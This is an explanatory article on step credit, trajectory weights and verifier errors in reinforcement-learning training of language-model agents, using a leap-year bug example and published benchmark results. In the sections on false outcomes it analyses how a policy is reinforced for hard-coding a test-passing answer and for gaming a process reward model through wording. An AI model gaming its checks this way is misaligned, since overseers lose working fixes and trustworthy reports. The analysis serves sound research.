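# Step credit, trajectory weighting and outcome verification in the training of self-improving AI agents

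## What does training take from the record of an attempt?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts, whereas ordinary supervised training uses examples that people have prepared. An AI agent here is a language model that works on a task over several turns. It issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Developers train the agent by letting it attempt many tasks, checking which attempts succeeded, and adjusting the model's parameters to make whatever it did in those attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next batch of attempts. This training is self-improving in a narrow sense, since in each round the model learns from trajectories that earlier versions of itself produced.

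The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A *step* is one model output and the observation that follows it, and a *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its actions, observations and outcome. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. It is usually a test suite for code and an answer checker for mathematics, and often another model in domains where success is harder to check. The *recorded outcome* is the verifier's decision, here always 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *true outcome* is whether the attempt did what the task's designer intended, and the training system has access to it only through the verifier.

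*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the many published algorithms to one procedure. The model generates several responses to each prompt drawn from a collection, an outside source labels the responses good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the labelled responses. The paper adds that this works only if the model or the engineer can already produce a correct response. Otherwise the procedure has nothing to reinforce, and no refinement of the algorithm can fix that.

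An agent's trajectory can be very long relative to the feedback it receives. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that trajectories typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Each attempt ends in a single success or failure. Training methods have to determine which steps deserve credit for that outcome, how much weight to give the whole attempt relative to others, and whether the recorded outcome is true. Most experiments on these questions use small open models on household, shopping, mathematics and coding tasks, so their results may not apply to the largest systems.

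The first of these problems is much older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called it "credit assignment" and asked how to assign credit for winning a game such as chess to the many decisions behind the win. Sutton's (1984) doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the version in which the decisions are spread over time.

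### The policy gradient

The quantity that training tries to raise is the average outcome of the policy's attempts. With outcomes of 0 and 1, this average is simply the probability of success. A *gradient* is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest, and the policy gradient is the gradient of the average outcome:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

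Here θ stands for the parameters, R for the outcome of a trajectory, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, where the state holds the task and everything so far in the attempt. For each attempt, training moves the parameters in the direction that would make its actions more likely, in proportion to the outcome. Averaged over many attempts, these moves point towards a higher probability of success.

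The formula uses the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns a sum over all possible trajectories, which is infeasible to compute, into an average that can be estimated by running the policy and sampling trajectories. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the derivative because they do not depend on θ. The trainer therefore needs no model of how the file system or the website behaves. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient this way from sampled attempts. Davis and Recht point out that the result closely resembles supervised learning, except that the model itself wrote the examples.

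With outcomes of 0 and 1, a failed attempt contributes nothing to this sum, and a successful one pushes up the probability of all its actions. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline*, roughly the outcome they would expect anyway, from each outcome. The difference is the *advantage*, which pushes the probability of an attempt's actions up if the attempt did better than expected and down if it did worse.

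An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict outcomes. That second model is typically about as large as the policy, and training it costs memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples a *group* of G attempts at the same task and compares them with one another:

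$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the recorded outcome of attempt i and std is the standard deviation of the group's outcomes. Every token of attempt i, and so every step, receives the same advantage $A_i$. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither device decides which attempts or steps get the credit. When all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the task teaches the policy nothing in that round.

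### Four attempts at one bug

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that should return the number of days in a month but returns 28 for every February. One test checks that the function returns 29 for February 2024. Another test is faulty because its time limit is so tight that it sometimes fails just because the machine is busy. The agent makes four attempts, each of five steps. It finds the function in step 1, reads the tests in step 2, runs them to reproduce the bug in step 3, edits the code in step 4, and submits in step 5.

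| Attempt | What step 4 does | True outcome | Recorded outcome | Recorded advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the leap-year rule | Success | Success | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Adds the leap-year rule; the faulty test then rejects it | Success | Failure | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | Returns 29 whenever the year is 2024 | Failure | Success | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Edits the wrong line | Failure | Failure | −1 | −1 |

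Two of the four recorded outcomes are successes, so the group mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives advantages of plus and minus one. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squared differences by three instead of four would give about 0.87 in place of 1.)

The recorded advantages have the wrong sign for attempts 2 and 3. Attempt 2 is a *false negative*, a success that the verifier records as a failure, and GRPO makes all five of its steps less likely, including the correct edit. Attempt 3 is a *false positive*, and GRPO makes the hard-coded answer more likely. The record of attempt 4 is accurate, but GRPO gives its first three steps the same penalty as its bad edit, even though they were as sensible as the first three steps of attempt 1.

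Both kinds of false record are plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which a program searched repeatedly for bad patches and found a known-incorrect one that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the same experiment, language models wrote repair tests, and 61.9% of these were defective and rejected the reference solution. An ordinary agent would presumably produce incorrect patches that pass less often than a program deliberately searching for them, at least before training starts to reward them.

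### The update in three parts

The policy gradient and GRPO both fit one general form. For a batch of trajectories i with steps t, the change in the parameters is proportional to

$$\sum_i \; w_i \sum_t \; c_{i,t}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The *trajectory weight* $w_i$ sets how strongly the whole attempt counts compared with others. The *step credit* $c_{i,t}$ is the part of the learning signal that goes to one step. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A step contains many tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The outcome enters through the credit. The trainer computes everything from the recorded outcome $\tilde r_i$, which is meant to equal the true outcome $r^*_i$ but may not.

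In GRPO, all five steps get the same credit, the recorded outcome minus the group mean, and the trajectory weight is one over the group's standard deviation. The split between the two factors is partly a convention, since a number that is constant within a trajectory can go in either. *DeepSeekMath* compares training methods using a similar scheme, which separates the source of the data, the reward function, and a "gradient coefficient" that scales the update on each token. The form above splits that coefficient into a weight and a credit because mistakes in the two have different consequences.

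### Uniform credit is noisy but right on average

Giving each step the full outcome of its attempt rewards or penalizes even steps that made no difference, but these errors cancel out over many groups. Suppose that at step 3, attempts 1 and 3 ran the tests with detailed output, attempts 2 and 4 ran them without it, and the choice affected nothing later. GRPO raises the probability of detailed output after this group, for no good reason. But attempts with detailed output fail as often as attempts without it, so other groups will lower that probability by about as much.

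*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) sets out the steps of the general argument. The expected outcome of taking action a in state s, usually written q(s, a), is the average final outcome the policy would get if it could continue from there many times. The outcome of one actual attempt is a single draw from the distribution of those outcomes. As an estimate of q(s, a), it is correct on average, but it also depends on chance events after the action.

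The other part concerns the baseline. For any baseline b(s) that is settled before the policy picks its action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] \;=\; b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to one, so when the parameters change, the changes in these probabilities add up to zero. A baseline that is the same for every action in a state therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. It can only change the variance, which is how widely the estimates from different batches scatter around the right value.

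GRPO departs slightly from this rule. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that a baseline must be independent of the sampled response to be unbiased, but GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the attempt's own outcome. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G attempts, or three quarters for a group of four, and leaves its direction unchanged. If all groups are the same size, this amounts to a somewhat lower learning rate.

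Mishra and colleagues nevertheless describe GRPO as biased when a task has several turns and rewards along the way, with a bias that grows from turn to turn. This is correct when GRPO's number is treated as an estimate of one particular step's advantage. The error they derive consists of the rewards already received plus the difference in value between the present state and the starting state, both of which are fixed before the agent acts. By the identity above, which appears in their own derivation, such a term drops out of the expected gradient and only adds noise. Uniform credit therefore still moves the policy in the right direction on average, even in long tasks.

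The noise can still ruin training in practice. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent attempts, so halving it takes four times as many. *DeepSeekMath* could use many attempts because they were short. It sampled 64 solutions for each question, none longer than 1,024 tokens. With the same credit for every token in a solution, its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts at a single bug would take more than eight million tokens, and many more irrelevant choices would share the credit for each outcome. Better step credit mainly reduces the number of attempts needed to get the same gradient.

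### Weights can change the objective

If trajectory weights vary with how often the policy succeeds at a task, they change the objective that the policy is trained to maximize. A weight that is the same for every attempt changes only the size of the update.

Davis and Recht work this out for *rejection sampling*, a popular method that discards failed attempts and fine-tunes on the average of the successful ones for each task. Suppose the policy makes ten attempts at each of two tasks, and succeeds once at the hard task and nine times at the easy one. The single success on the hard task then gets nine times the weight of each success on the easy task. Plain REINFORCE maximises the probability of success p, averaged over tasks. Rejection sampling maximises something close to the logarithm of p, and the match improves with more samples. The slope of the logarithm is 1/p, so a gain of one percentage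 point on a task with 10% success counts nine times as much as the same gain on a task with 90% success. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts emphasis between tasks, but by a different rule.

How much this matters depends on whether the tasks compete. With a single task, maximising p is equivalent to maximising log p. Davis and Recht also observe that a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would reach the same optimum under any of these objectives, though it might take a different path. Real training runs have limited parameters and budgets and stop well short of that optimum, so the choice of weights affects which tasks the policy gets good at. More attempts do not remove this effect, because they only give a more precise estimate of the gradient of whichever objective the weights define. A developer may have reasons to favour hard tasks, but it is a fault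 when somebody picks a weight to reduce noise and doesn't notice that it also changes the objective.

### False outcomes change the target

When the record contains false outcomes, the policy gradient raises the probability of recorded success, which may not be actual success. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

An example with invented numbers for step 4 of the bug shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the policy writes the real fix 30% of the time, the hard-coded answer 20% and a wrong edit 50%. The faulty test rejects 20% of real fixes, always passes the hard-coded answer and always rejects the wrong edit. The overall rate of recorded success is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. If the policy holds one adjustable score for each option and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, the gradient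 for an option is its probability times the gap between its success rate and the overall rate.

| Edit in step 4 | Gradient from recorded outcomes | Gradient from true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Real fix | +0.108 | +0.210 |
| Hard-coded answer | +0.112 | −0.060 |
| Wrong edit | −0.220 | −0.150 |

Training on the recorded outcomes reinforces the hard-coded answer slightly more strongly than the real fix. At first the real fix also becomes more likely and the wrong edits less likely, which looks like progress. But a policy that always wrote the real fix would record 80% success, while one that always hard-coded the answer would record 100% and repair nothing, so training on these records favours the second policy. Collecting a hundred times as many attempts would make the estimate of 0.112 more accurate but would not change its sign. Each round of training would also make the problem slightly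 worse in the next, because the new policy would hard-code the answer more often and a larger share of the new records would contain hard-coded answers.

Errors that occur at random, regardless of what the agent wrote, are less harmful. They multiply the signal by J, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, and the signal keeps its direction as long as J is above zero. The hard-coded answer is more harmful because the policy can choose it again.

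### When step credit brings its own bias

The result about uniform credit holds because every step receives an actual outcome minus a baseline. Many methods replace that outcome with a judgement of the step itself, often from a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps instead of the final result. Such a score can be far less noisy than the outcome of a long attempt, but it depends on a person's or a model's opinion of what a good step looks like.

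The baseline identity shows when that does harm. A judge's error vanishes from the expected gradient if it raises the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, because it then acts as a baseline. An error that raises some actions' scores relative to others remains, and more data will not average it away. A judge that overrated detailed test output would keep rewarding it in step 3 of every attempt, whereas uniform credit would have let that preference fade. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment of this kind, in which a policy was trained with GRPO against a process reward model. When its responses were rephrased, 43% of its gain in reward vanished, which means much of the gain had come from wording. Zhang therefore treats the scores of judges and process reward models as proxies until someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues from the step in question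 or takes a different action there.

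## How can comparing outcomes show which steps mattered?

Suppose an agent makes many ten-step attempts at a task, and only its choice in step 6 affects the result. It chooses well half the time. With a baseline of 0.5, uniform credit gives all ten steps +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. This credit rewards good choices and penalizes bad ones in step 6, but it is unrelated to the choices in the other nine steps, so it changes the policy for those steps at random.

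The credit that would avoid this is the true advantage of each action:

$$A(s,a) \;=\; q(s,a) - V(s)$$

As before, q(s, a) is the average outcome after taking action a in state s. V(s), the *value* of the state, is the policy's average outcome from s before it chooses an action. In the nine irrelevant steps, every action leads to the same average outcome, so the advantage is zero and training doesn't change the policy's choices there. Developers can't observe q or V directly, so they estimate them by training a model to predict outcomes, running new attempts from the middle of an old one, or comparing attempts that happened to reach the same state. Another approach is to delete a step and replay the rest.

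### Learned value functions

PPO's second model, the *critic*, estimates V for every state of an attempt. If these estimates are accurate, the change from one state to the next measures how much the step between them raised or lowered the chance of success.

In attempt 4 at the February bug, the agent edits the wrong line. The critic might predict 0.5 at the start and then 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 after the first four steps. The attempt fails, so the last value is 0. The changes are 0, +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Reading the tests helped a little, the wrong edit did most of the harm, and submitting it removed the remaining chance of a repair. The changes add up to −0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction, because every prediction in between is added once and subtracted once.

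Such a change is a *temporal-difference error*. *Generalised advantage estimation*, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, adds up the errors from the present step onwards, with weights that shrink:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here r is the reward at a step, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. In the example, only the last step can bring a reward, and γ is 1. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of what happened later counts towards the present step.

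| Step of attempt 4 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the function | 0 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| 2. Reads the tests | +0.1 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
| 3. Runs the tests | 0 | −0.28 | −0.6 |
| 4. Edits the wrong line | −0.5 | −0.55 | −0.6 |
| 5. Submits | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When λ is 1, the sum equals the outcome minus V(s_t), as *TPPO* (2026) shows for tasks with a single final reward. The early steps then share the penalty for the later mistake, much as they do under uniform credit. When λ is 0, the penalty falls on the edit, but only if the critic's estimates are accurate.

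An error in V(s_t) only adds noise, by the baseline identity, because the agent has not yet chosen its action. But an error in V(s_{t+1}) can depend on that action, so with a small λ it biases the credit just as a judge's error would. A larger λ reduces this bias but adds noise from later events.

Critics for language models can predict value poorly. *VinePPO* (2024) compared value predictions with ground truth for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on the MATH benchmark and found that the PPO critic's predictions were biased. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) tests separately whether critics can distinguish good responses from bad ones and whether they can follow changes in value within one response. A critic that can only distinguish between responses is of little use for step credit. If its prediction hardly changes during an attempt, the differences between successive predictions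 are close to zero, and with λ at 1 every step gets nearly the same credit.

The results for agents conflict on whether PPO, which uses a critic, does better than GRPO, which doesn't. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports results for small open Qwen2.5 models trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With 1.5 billion parameters, PPO succeeded on 54.4% of tasks and GRPO on 72.8%. With 7 billion, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.5% for PPO and 81.8% for GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 29-point gap between the two papers' PPO results at that size suggests that the details of the set-up matter at least as much as whether there is a critic. Most of the newer methods don't use a critic.

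### Changes in the predicted outcome

Predicting the outcome can also assign credit to steps without a PPO critic. For general reinforcement learning, *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to predict the result of a whole episode. It then splits the predicted result into contributions from each state and action, according to the summary in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). The agent receives its reward at the steps that changed the prediction instead of at the end. In one set of artificial tasks, making the reward delay five times as long made a Monte Carlo method take nearly seven times as long to learn, but hardly changed RUDDER's learning time.

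Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a predictor at all. Their agents answer hard search questions, and the training data contain the correct answer to each. They freeze a copy of the model as it was before training and measure, after every tool call, how probable this copy makes the correct answer given the transcript so far. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls. It is at most zero, so the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where ε is a small constant. The value of a state after k calls, and the credit for the next call (the resulting change in value), are

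$$V(S_k) = \log \frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad c_{k+1} = \log d_k - \log d_{k+1}$$

A call that halves the gap receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. The ratio matters because equal absolute reductions can remove different shares of the remaining uncertainty. Leaving ε aside, a reduction from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half of it, while a reduction from 5.1 to 5.0 removes almost none. As with attempt 4, the credits telescope, so their sum depends only on the first and last states, and an agent cannot increase its total credit by adding useless searches.

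One-step credit can miss a useful call. For example, a search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes more probable only when the agent opens one, so the search receives no credit. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over the present call and the next two, although the credits then no longer telescope exactly. They add this average, with a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary GRPO advantage, with a weight of 1.

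On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of search questions with a fixed document collection, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 after TRACE. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. Both methods used the same data, tools and final reward, so the comparison is fair, although Tao and colleagues warn that their controlled ablations are single training runs. They also show that too much step credit hurts performance. With the longest look-ahead they tried, the score fell to 28.9, below plain GRPO.

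The method adds little computation, since the frozen model scores all the states of an attempt in one pass. Its main restriction is that it needs a short, known answer. The February bug has many correct patches, so the probability of any one of them would be a poor measure of progress. Even for search questions, the probability reflects how predictable the answer is to the frozen model, not how likely the policy is to succeed. A page that lists the right name among ten wrong ones could raise the probability even if the policy would still be likely to pick a wrong name.

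### Continuing from the middle of an attempt

Sampling can replace prediction altogether. VinePPO returns to a state in the middle of a solution, lets the current policy finish from there K times, and takes the average outcome as the value of that state. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) writes this out for step i of a solution y with

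$$\hat A_i \;=\; \hat V(y_{1:i}) - \hat V(y_{1:i-1}), \qquad \hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

where each R is the outcome of one continuation from s. The estimate has no bias, because it averages real outcomes of the policy in question.

Running continuations from each state takes a lot of computation, however. With eight continuations, the standard error of a value near 0.5 is about 0.18, and the standard error of the difference between two such values is 0.25. The wrong edit in attempt 4, which lowered the value by 0.5, would be just detectable, but the gain of 0.1 from reading the tests would not. Detecting a change of 0.1 at two standard errors would take about 200 continuations from each state. Longer attempts need still more computation. In the SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites, with 64 turns per attempt, eight continuations from every turn would take about as much computation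 as 256 full attempts, since each continuation runs on average for half the length of an attempt.

Several methods therefore sample from fewer places. PROVER, from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a judging model to compare trajectories and pick one segment that may have been decisive. PROVER then samples continuations only at the two ends of that segment. This takes much less compute, but it doesn't measure decisive steps outside the segment.

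Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use the new continuations directly as training data. For each problem, they sample ordinary solutions until one fails, go back to a step in the failed solution, and sample several new endings from there. These endings form their own GRPO group, which doesn't update the shared beginning, so differences in outcome affect only what came after the reset. In *random-reset policy optimisation* (RRPO), the algorithm picks the step at random. In *self-reset policy optimisation* (SRPO), the model identifies the first wrong step in its own failed solution, and the new endings start just before it.

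They argue on theoretical grounds that most resets are wasted. Let p be the share of visited states in which some action is clearly better than what the policy usually does. Resetting only to those states reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of roughly 1/p. For p = 0.1, this means a hundred times fewer samples and about ten times the guaranteed improvement. The proof assumes an oracle that recognises such states, and a model that looks for its own mistakes is an imperfect substitute.

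In the experiments, RRPO did about as well as GRPO, so going back to a random step did not help by itself. SRPO had the best average on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B, using a similar number of samples. Samanta and colleagues trained the models on olympiad mathematics, but the improvements came in other subjects, which makes them hard to interpret. On olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% with no training. On commonsense questions, SRPO reached 80.6% and GRPO 66.1%, but GRPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The result on coding problems is clearer, since SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO. The coding experiments used the same problems for training and testing, with some of each problem's tests held back for evaluation.

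New endings succeeded more often when the model's diagnosis led it to restart early enough to remove the first error. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to locate the first error in failed coding solutions, and about half of the model's own resets started at or before that point. At least one of four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the reset came too late to remove the error.

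All methods of this kind must be able to return to the earlier state. For a mathematics solution, that state is just the text so far. But an agent may have edited files or placed an order, and feeding the old transcript back to the model does not undo either. Developers need an environment that can save and restore its state, which rules out irreversible actions such as sending a real email. Even then, a difference between branches identifies a cause only under further conditions that Zhang sets out.

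Sampled values can also divide credit unevenly between steps that only work together. Suppose a bug needs edits in two files, and the policy rarely makes the second edit after the first. Nearly all continuations from the first edit fail, so its measured value is close to zero. In the rare attempt that contains both edits, the second gets almost all the credit. This is the correct advantage for the current policy, but it doesn't reflect that the task needed both edits.

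### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, and these attempts often pass through the same states. Feng and colleagues use the overlap to get step credit without any extra sampling. Their method, GiGPO, first computes the usual GRPO advantage for each attempt, $A^E$. It then collects all the steps that any attempt in the group took from the same state and compares what followed:

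$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{F}, \qquad A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t$$

The mean covers the steps taken from that state. F is either the standard deviation of their returns or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1.

Their illustration is a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks a wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. Another clicks to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per step (an invented figure), the right click has a return of 0.9, the wrong click two steps earlier has 0.73, and the click to the next page has 0. These returns rank the clicks sensibly, but their mean is 0.54, so the wrong click still gets a positive credit of about 0.19 because the agent recovered from it.

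On ALFWorld, the version with the standard deviation raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 90.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On WebShop, the version with F = 1 did better, raising the rate from 56.8% to 67.4% for the smaller model and from 66.1% to 75.2% for the larger. These are averages over three random seeds. The extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

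This works because more than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred within a group. Early in training, over a fifth of these step groups had ten or more members from only eight attempts, so agents were returning to the same state within a single attempt. Feng and colleagues attribute these repeats to loops and invalid actions, so part of the early benefit probably comes from learning to avoid them.

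States recur less often in many environments. In the search experiments of Tao and colleagues, GiGPO scored lower than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, with 27.7 against 30.0 for the smaller model and 33.0 against 36.4 for the larger. Feng and colleagues argue that it should do no worse, because it reduces to GRPO if no state recurs. Tao and colleagues did not test why it did worse. One plausible reason is that the states GiGPO treats as matching are not really the same.

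Two coding agents may both see the message "1 test failed". One has found the faulty function and needs only a small correction, while the other has not opened the right file. A method that matches on the latest observation would compare their next actions as if they faced the same problem. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) objects to grouping by repeated states because it can compare decisions made after different amounts of progress. Approximate matching may add to the problem. *STAPO* (2026) matches structured observations exactly but free text by similarity, which produces more matches but risks more false ones.

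HGPO, from *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), groups steps at several levels, according to how much history they share. Steps that share only the current observation form a large group, and those that also share the preceding steps form smaller, better-matched ones. HGPO uses adaptive weights to combine the advantages from all these groups. It needs a history that divides cleanly into steps, so it cannot be applied directly to agents that summarise their past into a memory.

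SALT, the method of Li and colleagues, builds a graph from the attempts in a group. It defines a state as the last h pairs of action and observation, and merges two steps when they have the same starting state, action and resulting state. Each of the n merged steps then gets the average of their GRPO advantages,

$$\hat A' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat A_j$$

and every unmerged step keeps its original advantage. A step that successful and failed attempts have in common thus ends up with a credit near zero.

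With h = 3, SALT improved GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 81.8% to 85.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test set. On the harder test set, the results table shows a rise from 36.3% to only 36.8%, although the paper's text gives the starting figure as 30.1%. The experiments with h support the objection about history. When Li and colleagues matched on only the latest action and observation, SALT did worse than plain GRPO. At h = 5, there were so few matches that the benefit almost disappeared. With groups of four attempts, SALT also did slightly worse than GRPO.

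The four attempts at the February bug show why small groups are risky. All four were in the same state before step 3, where attempts 1 and 3 ran the tests with detailed output and attempts 2 and 4 ran them without it. One attempt in each pair actually succeeded, so with the true outcomes, GiGPO's step comparison would give neither kind of output any credit. At step 4 it would compare attempt 1 with attempt 3 and attempt 2 with attempt 4, and in both pairs it would correctly give the leap-year rule +1 and the other edit −1. But training has only the recorded outcomes, in which both attempts with detailed output succeeded and both without it failed. Running the tests with detailed output therefore gets +1 and running them without it gets −1, while the edits get zero because the attempts in each pair have the same recorded result. Two false records have moved the credit from the decisive step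 to an irrelevant one. In a group of four, chance could cause the same error even if the records were accurate.

Step comparisons are thus more precise than the GRPO advantage but rest on fewer attempts. GiGPO adds the two signals in fixed proportions. GACA, the method of *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), varies the proportions from step to step:

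$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{\,0.5\,(1 + 0.5\,c_t),\; 1\,\}$$

This λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the λ of generalised advantage estimation. The score $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, relative to the average response in the same attempt. A response of average improbability gives the step comparison a weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as improbable gives it the full weight. The idea is that an improbable response often marks a point where the policy's probability was spread over different actions, and where the choice is more likely to matter.

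On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the GRPO-style advantage alone reached 85.9% success, the step comparison alone 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1%, and GACA 96.9%. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get the larger weight. However, GACA's figures come from one trained model per size, and the 96.9% is from the best checkpoint over 300 updates. An improbable response is also not always consequential, since an agent may word a routine action unusually.

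### Removing a step and replaying the rest

An agent can complete its task despite taking unnecessary steps, such as going into the bathroom before fetching clothes from a cabinet, and the methods above may reward those steps. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test each step of a successful attempt by leaving it out.

The procedure goes through the attempt from beginning to end. For each step t, it identifies the later actions that would be impossible without it, such as taking an object from a cabinet that step t opened. It removes step t, these dependent steps and any steps already found redundant, then runs the remaining actions in the environment. If the task still succeeds, the procedure labels step t and its dependents as redundant. Otherwise, it labels step t as necessary. The replay requires a resettable environment but no new output from the policy, because it reuses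 recorded actions.

A failed replay does not prove that the omitted step was needed. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The trip to the bathroom and back is unnecessary, but if the replay leaves out only the return, the agent is stuck in the bathroom and fails. Testing the steps in order solves this case, because the procedure tests the trip to the bathroom first and finds it redundant. But the order can also make a label arbitrary. If an agent saves the same correct edit twice, removing the first edit does no harm, and the second then counts as necessary.

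A larger gap is that replaying a run without an information-gathering step can't show whether the agent needed the information. If the February agent's edit is replayed without the step where it read the tests, the edit still works, but the agent might never have written it without reading them. Wen and colleagues therefore label all information-gathering steps as necessary without testing them. ALFWorld and WebShop have few such steps, but three of the five steps in the February bug gather information.

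TrajEvolve uses the labels to train a second small model, which then recognises redundant steps while the policy trains. The policy loses some reward for redundancy and gets a bonus for each necessary step. The method also trains the policy on edited versions of old attempts. It either cuts out redundant steps or returns to the first mistake and lets the policy continue from there. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TrajEvolve reached 92.2% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 86.7% and 67.2% for GiGPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 95.3% and 82.0%, compared with 88.3% and 68.8% for GiGPO. Its successful ALFWorld attempts took 7.9 steps on average, compared with 8.8 for GiGPO and 11.3 for GRPO.

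Only part of this gain comes from step credit. Removing the edited attempts from training hurt performance more than removing the step credit did. Wen and colleagues also prepared the second model with about 2,000 successful attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model, data that GiGPO did not have.

### How far the results can be compared

Most of these methods have been tested on ALFWorld with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives the published success rates in per cent, and each row's figures come from that method's own experiments.

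| Method | Whole-attempt credit only | GiGPO or a fixed mixture | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8 | – | 86.7 |
| SALT | 81.8 | – | 85.2 |
| TrajEvolve | 78.1 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| HGPO | – | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| GACA | 85.9 | 93.1 | 96.9 |

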